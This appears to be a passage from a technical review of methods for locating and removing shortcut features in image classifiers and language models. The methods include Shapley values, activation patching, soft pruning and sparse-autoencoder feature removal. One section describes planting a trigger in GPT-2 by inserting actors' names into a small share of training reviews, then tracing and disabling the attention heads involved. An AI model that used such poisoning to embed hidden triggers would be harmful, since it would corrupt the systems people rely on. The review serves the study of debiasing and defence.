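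Relevance propagation divides the output among the inputs in proportion to what each one sends. The units send 4 and 1, so they get 80% and 20% of the 3, or 2.4 and 0.6. This simple variant, one of several, ignores the subtracted 2. In a deep network, the method repeats the division layer by layer, from the class score down. Integrated gradients, a related method, scales both units up from zero together and averages the slope along the way. The slope is 0 for the first 40% and 1 for the rest, so it averages 0.6. Multiplying that by 4 and 1 again gives 2.4 and 0.6.

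The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among the players. It averages what a part adds over all the orders in which the parts could join. Colour adds 2 if it joins first and 3 if it joins after shape, while shape adds 0 or 1. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply this to the filters of image networks. If $V(S)$ is the performance of the network with only the filters in $S$ working, the value of filter $i$ among $n$ filters is

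$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Shapley values account for redundancy better than deletion scores do. If either of two colour filters is enough for a shortcut, deleting one changes nothing, so both have a deletion score of zero. A Shapley value averages a filter's contribution over every order in which the filters could be added. Each colour filter contributes the whole effect when it is added before the other, which happens in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of half the effect.

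Activation patching replaces a part's activity with its activity on a different input. If the same digit on another background gives a colour output of 2, putting that value into the original run lowers the neuron's output from 3 to 1. If the colour unit outputs 4 for every image, patching has no effect, although deletion still lowers the output by 3. Patching therefore avoids the mistake that Yavuz's experiment exposed, where deleted neurons had supplied only a constant. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect on a measurement $m$ of replacing an activity $a$ with $a'$, and its fast approximation, as

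$$m(x\mid a\leftarrow a')-m(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a'-a)$$

This approximation, called attribution patching, needs only two forward runs and one backward run to score every part of the network. Like activation times gradient, it can be inaccurate when the slope changes between the two values.

### Class pathways and inactive neurons

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for the filters that an image classifier needs for one particular image. Their method is a borderline case, because it does learn a soft mask, and a new one for every image. It multiplies the output of each filter by a gate $\lambda_k$ that starts at 1, then adjusts the gates for 30 steps to minimise

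$$-\sum_c p_c\log q_c+0.05\sum_k|\lambda_k|$$

Here $p_c$ is the full network's probability for class $c$ and $q_c$ is the gated network's. The first term keeps the predictions similar and the second pushes gates towards zero. Of the gates tried that leave the predicted class unchanged, the method keeps those with the lowest loss.

Across the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, an image's pathway contained an average of 13.5% of VGG-16's filters. Switching off the most important 1% of the pathway, or 0.13% of all filters, lowered accuracy by 34 points. Images of the same class had similar pathways, and the similarity increased in higher layers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the pathways reflect what the images have in common.

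Some of that similarity could come from the search itself. The network usually predicts the same class for two zebra images, so both searches favour filters that support the "zebra" score. Another result in the same paper fits this explanation. When a tiny, deliberately chosen change that a person wouldn't notice makes the network misclassify an image, the pathway in the higher layers resembles that of the wrong class. The gates can also take any value up to 10, so they can rescale filters as well as select them.

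Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found a more basic problem. A small set of neurons can reproduce the network's output for an image even though some of them were inactive when the full network processed that image. For example, a neuron that receives +1 from one unit and −2 from another outputs zero because the sum is negative. Deleting the second unit makes the neuron output 1, so the pruned network can use a neuron that contributed nothing to the original output.

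One pruning method always deletes the least important *active* neuron and spares the inactive ones. After it removed 90% of the neurons in VGG-16, about 69% of those left had originally been inactive. Because the method was designed to fail, this figure shows what is possible rather than what is typical. With the gates of Wang and colleagues, the share was about 8%, and it was higher when the gates started at random values instead of 1.

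Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing pathways by contribution scores. An inactive neuron scores zero under activation times gradient, integrated gradients and the Shapley value, so it never enters the pathway. They also generated images that maximise the class score using only one pathway. For a photograph of figs, the pathways chosen by contribution scores produced recognisable figs with 98% of the neurons removed, while most of the pathways found by pruning produced images resembling noise.

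A successful mask may not show how the full network works, because it can activate neurons that were originally inactive. When the goal is to remove a shortcut, though, using such a neuron is not always a mistake. A neuron that detects the shape of a seven may stay inactive on a red background because colour filters suppress it. Deleting those filters would let it respond, and it would be the kind of robust part that the searches in earlier sections were looking for. A useful check would be to run the full network on images with neutral backgrounds. If the neuron responds to sevens there, the network learned the shape detector during training, and the mask only stopped the colour filters from suppressing it.

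### Neuron Shapley

Calculating exact Shapley values is impossible for large networks because the number of subsets doubles with each filter, and Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, has 17,216 filters. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by removing filters in random orders. They stop each run once the network has too few filters to work, and they stop sampling a filter once it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. They remove a filter by fixing its output at its average over many images, which preserves any constant that later layers rely on.

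The network's accuracy depends heavily on a few filters. Removing the 10 with the highest values lowered accuracy on held-out images from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

To find filters that serve a single class, they scored each filter by its contribution to accuracy on that class instead of overall accuracy. They also excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For the class "carousel", removing the top 10 of the remaining filters lowered accuracy to 20%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Three other classes showed similarly large drops when 40 filters were removed, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. However, with 1,000 classes in ImageNet, overall accuracy is a poor test of specificity, as it was for the bed and waterfall units of Zhou and colleagues. A table of the accuracy lost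 on every class would show whether the filters are as class-specific as they appear.

One of the filters for "dumbbell" responds to dumbbell shapes. Another responds to people with visible arms, probably because they often appear in photographs of dumbbells. The second filter looks like part of a shortcut, but it improves accuracy on ordinary test images, so it gets one of the highest contribution scores when those images are used for scoring. Contribution scores can identify a harmful filter only if they are computed on data where the filter lowers accuracy.

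Ghorbani and Zou's experiment on biased filters uses data of that kind. They trained SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, to recognise gender in CelebA faces. It was 98% accurate on CelebA but only 54.7% on Black women in PPB, a collection with equal numbers of Black and white women and men. They used accuracy on PPB as the performance measure and removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values, meaning those that lowered accuracy the most on average.

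Accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on CelebA dropped slightly. Neuron conductance, a competing score based on integrated gradients, required removing 105 filters to raise the average to 88.7%, while Shapley values gave a better result with far fewer removals. The labels and balanced groups of PPB determined which filters to remove, so nobody had to inspect the filters or name a spurious feature. But the paper's main text does not mention setting aside part of PPB for testing. If the same faces were used to choose the filters and measure the result, the reported improvement is probably too high.

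The paper does not test whether the bias returns, for instance after further training on CelebA. Its experiment on adversarial attacks, which use tiny changes to an image to cause a chosen error, gives some reason to check. Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 lowered the success rate of such attacks from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by seven points. The repaired network was still vulnerable to new attacks designed specifically for it, which exploited weaknesses that the removal had left in place.

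The paper also reports results for a second SqueezeNet, trained with dropout on its filters. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, so single filters mattered less, but removing its top 30 filters still destroyed its performance. Dropout can therefore make each filter less important while the network still depends on a fairly small group. Because this test measured overall performance rather than performance on single classes, it only partly supports the earlier suggestion that dropout may explain why Csordás and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues disagree about class-exclusive weights.

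### Pruning responses that clean data do not use

Neuron Shapley needs examples that expose the bias. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) addresses the case where the user has none. (A Clever Hans strategy is a shortcut, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people.) The user has a classifier from someone else and a small set of images, but cannot see the training data. The classifier labels these images correctly, and relevance maps highlight the right parts of them. It might still treat a copyright tag as evidence for "horse", but the user can't discover this by testing on these images if none of them has a tag.

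Their method weakens the network's response to anything that the clean images do not activate. Take a weight $w_{\text{old}}$ on a unit with output $a$. In the simplest version, the new weight $w$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,(w-w_{\text{old}})^2+\lambda w^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the clean images. The first term preserves the unit's contribution on those images, and the second makes the network less sensitive to the unit in general. Setting the derivative to zero gives

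$$w=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]+\lambda}\;w_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1. A unit that detects horses and has an average squared output of 4 keeps 98% of its weight, while one that detects copyright tags and has an average squared output of 0.01 keeps 9%. This is soft pruning, because the weights shrink but usually don't reach zero.

The basic version can separate a shortcut from the rest of the network's computation only if the two use different neurons. A second version, PCA-EGEM, applies the same formula to combinations of neurons. It chooses them by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most on the clean images. Linhardt and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST by adding various spurious features to the digit eight. Both worked when the feature was a few bright pixels in a corner, but only PCA-EGEM worked when it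 was blur, a missing lower half or a shift in colour. Saha and colleagues also found that directions worked better than single neurons for separating two functions in one network.

They use the strongest pruning setting that lowers accuracy on the user's own data by at most 5%. They then test the network on clean images and on the same images with the spurious feature added to each one.

- **Digits.** With the corner pixels added, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy. PCA-EGEM removed nearly all of the difference, and every method they tried stayed within 4% of the original clean accuracy.
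- **Skin lesions.** The spurious feature was a coloured patch. PCA-EGEM was the only method to raise accuracy on images with patches by more than ten points, but it did not eliminate the effect.
- **Mountain bikes.** The spurious feature was a grey frame around the picture. No method improved on the original, probably because the frame had little effect to begin with and the pruning cost more than it gained.
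- **Film reviews.** A language model had learned that the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" meant a positive review. With this sentence added to every review, accuracy was 50% before pruning and 88.8% after. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.4% to 90.1%.

Ordinary retraining on clean data was less reliable. On the skin lesions, it improved accuracy on clean images but left accuracy on images with patches almost unchanged, because training on clean images did not penalize the network for using patches. Retraining on the small dataset can also introduce new shortcuts, whereas soft pruning can only reduce existing responses.

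The user does not need to identify the shortcut but must supply data without it. Linhardt and colleagues knew the spurious features and removed the affected images from the clean sets, which a real user could not do as reliably. Missing even a few images can make a large difference. If 5% of the clean images had a copyright tag and the tag unit output 3 for each, its average squared output would be at least 0.45, and it would keep 82% of its weight. The method also seems unsuitable for coloured backgrounds like those of Biased MNIST. Every image has some colour, so the units that respond to colour stay active and the pruning preserves them.

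The network loses whatever the clean images don't show, and clean accuracy tends to fall when fewer images are used. Linhardt and colleagues also tried the method on a CelebA classifier for blond hair, using 200 faces from each class for which the relevance maps highlighted the hair. Before pruning, the network treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. Afterwards it found more of the blond people among men and among people with ties or goatees, but fewer among people with hats and in blurred photographs, where the hair is hard to see and weaker cues are useful. We would expect this kind of loss from Nahon and colleagues' argument about tasks that depend on the spurious feature.

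*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) takes another approach to the problem of missing examples, and generates them.

### A profession classifier that relies on gender

Marks and colleagues let a person decide which parts are biased. A person can do this only if the parts are understandable, which single neurons in language models often are not. They therefore used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that rewrite the activity $\mathbf{h}$ of a layer as a sum of a few learned features:

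$$\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{r}+\sum_k s_k\mathbf{d}_k$$

Each feature is a direction $\mathbf{d}_k$ with a strength $s_k$, and for any input most strengths are zero. The vector $\mathbf{c}$ is constant, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the part the features don't capture, which accounts for between 1 and 15% of the variance. There are 64 times as many features as dimensions in the layer, so each feature can be more specific than a neuron.

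The test task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million weights, and then applied their method, SHIFT:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, using integrated gradients, and keep those above a threshold. This left 67 features.
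2. Look at the texts that activate each feature most and at the words whose probabilities it changes, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.
3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows the percentage of outputs that matched the profession and the percentage that matched the gender. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, show the accuracy on aligned biographies (male professors and female nurses) and on conflicting ones.

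| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
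| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

Removing the features raised accuracy on conflicting biographies by 60 points and lowered it on aligned ones by about 7 points. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the original model could use gender to get almost every aligned case right.

The further training is a good test of whether the bias comes back, because gender was still a perfect predictor in the training data and the classifier could have found another way to use it. Instead, the match with gender fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%, and the match with profession rose. Fine-tuning with the ordinary loss had a very different effect on the image networks of Park and colleagues, where the choice of mask did little to protect against the bias. One reason may be that Pythia had already learned about professions and gender from general text, so the classifier needed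 only a few weights to use that knowledge. This prior learning also explains how the method can succeed with a perfect correlation, while Pagliardini and colleagues found almost no trace of the harder feature in networks trained from scratch on such data.

However, the match with gender measures only the classifier's output, so information about gender may remain in other features or in the part of the activity that the autoencoders miss. A newly trained probe could test for this, as one did for the coloured backgrounds.

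Marks and colleagues say the method can be used without knowing the unwanted cue in advance, but in this experiment they knew it, and gender is easy to recognise. Judges who knew only the task might have kept some of the 55 features or removed useful ones. Deleting 55 of the 67 features at random would also have been a helpful control, since removing that many changes the classifier a great deal whichever ones are chosen.

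Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with neurons, but gave it up because they could not interpret the neurons. Even when they used balanced data to choose the neurons, removing 55 left a strong dependence on gender, as the table shows. In a separate test on grammar, fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because the feature circuits also included the remainders that the features did not capture, each of which is a whole vector. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can also be small.

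### Attention heads that respond to an actor's name

Pythia learned its gender bias from general text. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead planted a shortcut to control its strength. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into 0.3% of the training reviews, using a "good" actor for positive reviews and a "bad" actor for negative ones, both chosen arbitrarily.

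That was enough to lower accuracy by 33 points on average when the name conflicted with the review. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every conflicting review. An actor's name that appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews still lowered accuracy by 4 points, even when just 80% of those reviews belonged to the expected class.

To locate the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on positive reviews with the bad actor's name, then patched in activity from the same reviews with a random name. Using path patching, they could also control which later parts received the replaced activity. Three attention heads in the last two layers had the strongest direct effect on the answer, and their input came mainly from the first feedforward layer. Apparently the feedforward layers retrieve what the model has learned about the name, and the heads then pass a sentiment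 signal to the position where the model gives its answer, regardless of what the rest of the review says.

Patching only this route from the bad actor into reviews with random names reproduced 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the rest must come through other routes. Switching off the heads had a larger effect, as the table of accuracies shows.

| Review | Name | Before (%) | After (%) |
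|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive | Bad actor | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Positive | Good actor | 97.7 | 89.4 |
| Negative | Original | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Negative | Good actor | 31.6 | 61.8 |
| Negative | Bad actor | 88.7 | 74.8 |

The average accuracy drop on conflicting reviews shrank from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original names barely changed. Accuracy fell on aligned reviews, where the names had inflated it. The bad actor's name now lowers accuracy on positive reviews by less than one point, but the good actor's name still lowers accuracy on negative reviews by 11. The patching experiment used the bad actor's name, so it may have missed heads that respond mainly to the good actor's.

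This shortcut involves three heads, so it also looks more concentrated than the gender bias in BERT, which Joniak and Aizawa found spread across many heads. A name planted in a few dozen reviews may be easier to isolate than a stereotype that appears throughout the pretraining text.

Path patching requires someone to know which name is suspicious, but Eshuijs and colleagues also propose a score that does not. For each head with a strong effect on the answer, they multiply the attention the head pays to a word by how strongly the information it would carry from that word favours one label. The word's score is the sum of these products over the heads. The method needs only one run of the model, while LIME, a common alternative, took 3,000. The score separated the planted names from random ones better than either of two standard methods on one measure, and about as well as LIME on another.

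A high score does not prove that a word is a shortcut, since "good" and the rating "4/10" also score highly. A person still has to decide which words the model should use. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for deleted ones, so a shortcut may partly recover without retraining. Their table measures accuracy after any such compensation, so the effect cannot have been large here. They expect more complicated cases to need more precise edits than switching off whole heads.

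### Scores in larger language models

Pythia-70M and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards, and it is unclear how well these methods work on larger models. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) uses contribution scores for all three purposes in its title. Compression removes the parts with the lowest scores on general text. Correction needs a different comparison, because a part that contributes to an unwanted behaviour may also contribute to many others.

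*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found this kind of separation difficult. It tried to identify the neurons that matter for reasoning in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The obvious measure, each neuron's effect on the probability of the final answer, saturated in every such model, probably because the written reasoning already makes the answer almost certain. If the answer's probability is 0.999, the slope of its logarithm with respect to the answer's score is only 0.001, so the differences between neurons almost vanish.

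Pruning by this measure destroyed the models' accuracy on reasoning problems but hardly changed how well they predicted ordinary text, so the usual check on a pruned language model would have missed the damage. The neurons that mattered for reasoning also could not be separated from those that mattered in general.

The effects of single neurons cancelled one another as well, and the paper could not trace importance to groups smaller than about 100 neurons. It did not test shortcuts, but if a shortcut in a large model is spread out in the same way, ranking neurons by their individual scores could miss it. A safer test would be to remove whole groups and compare the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size.
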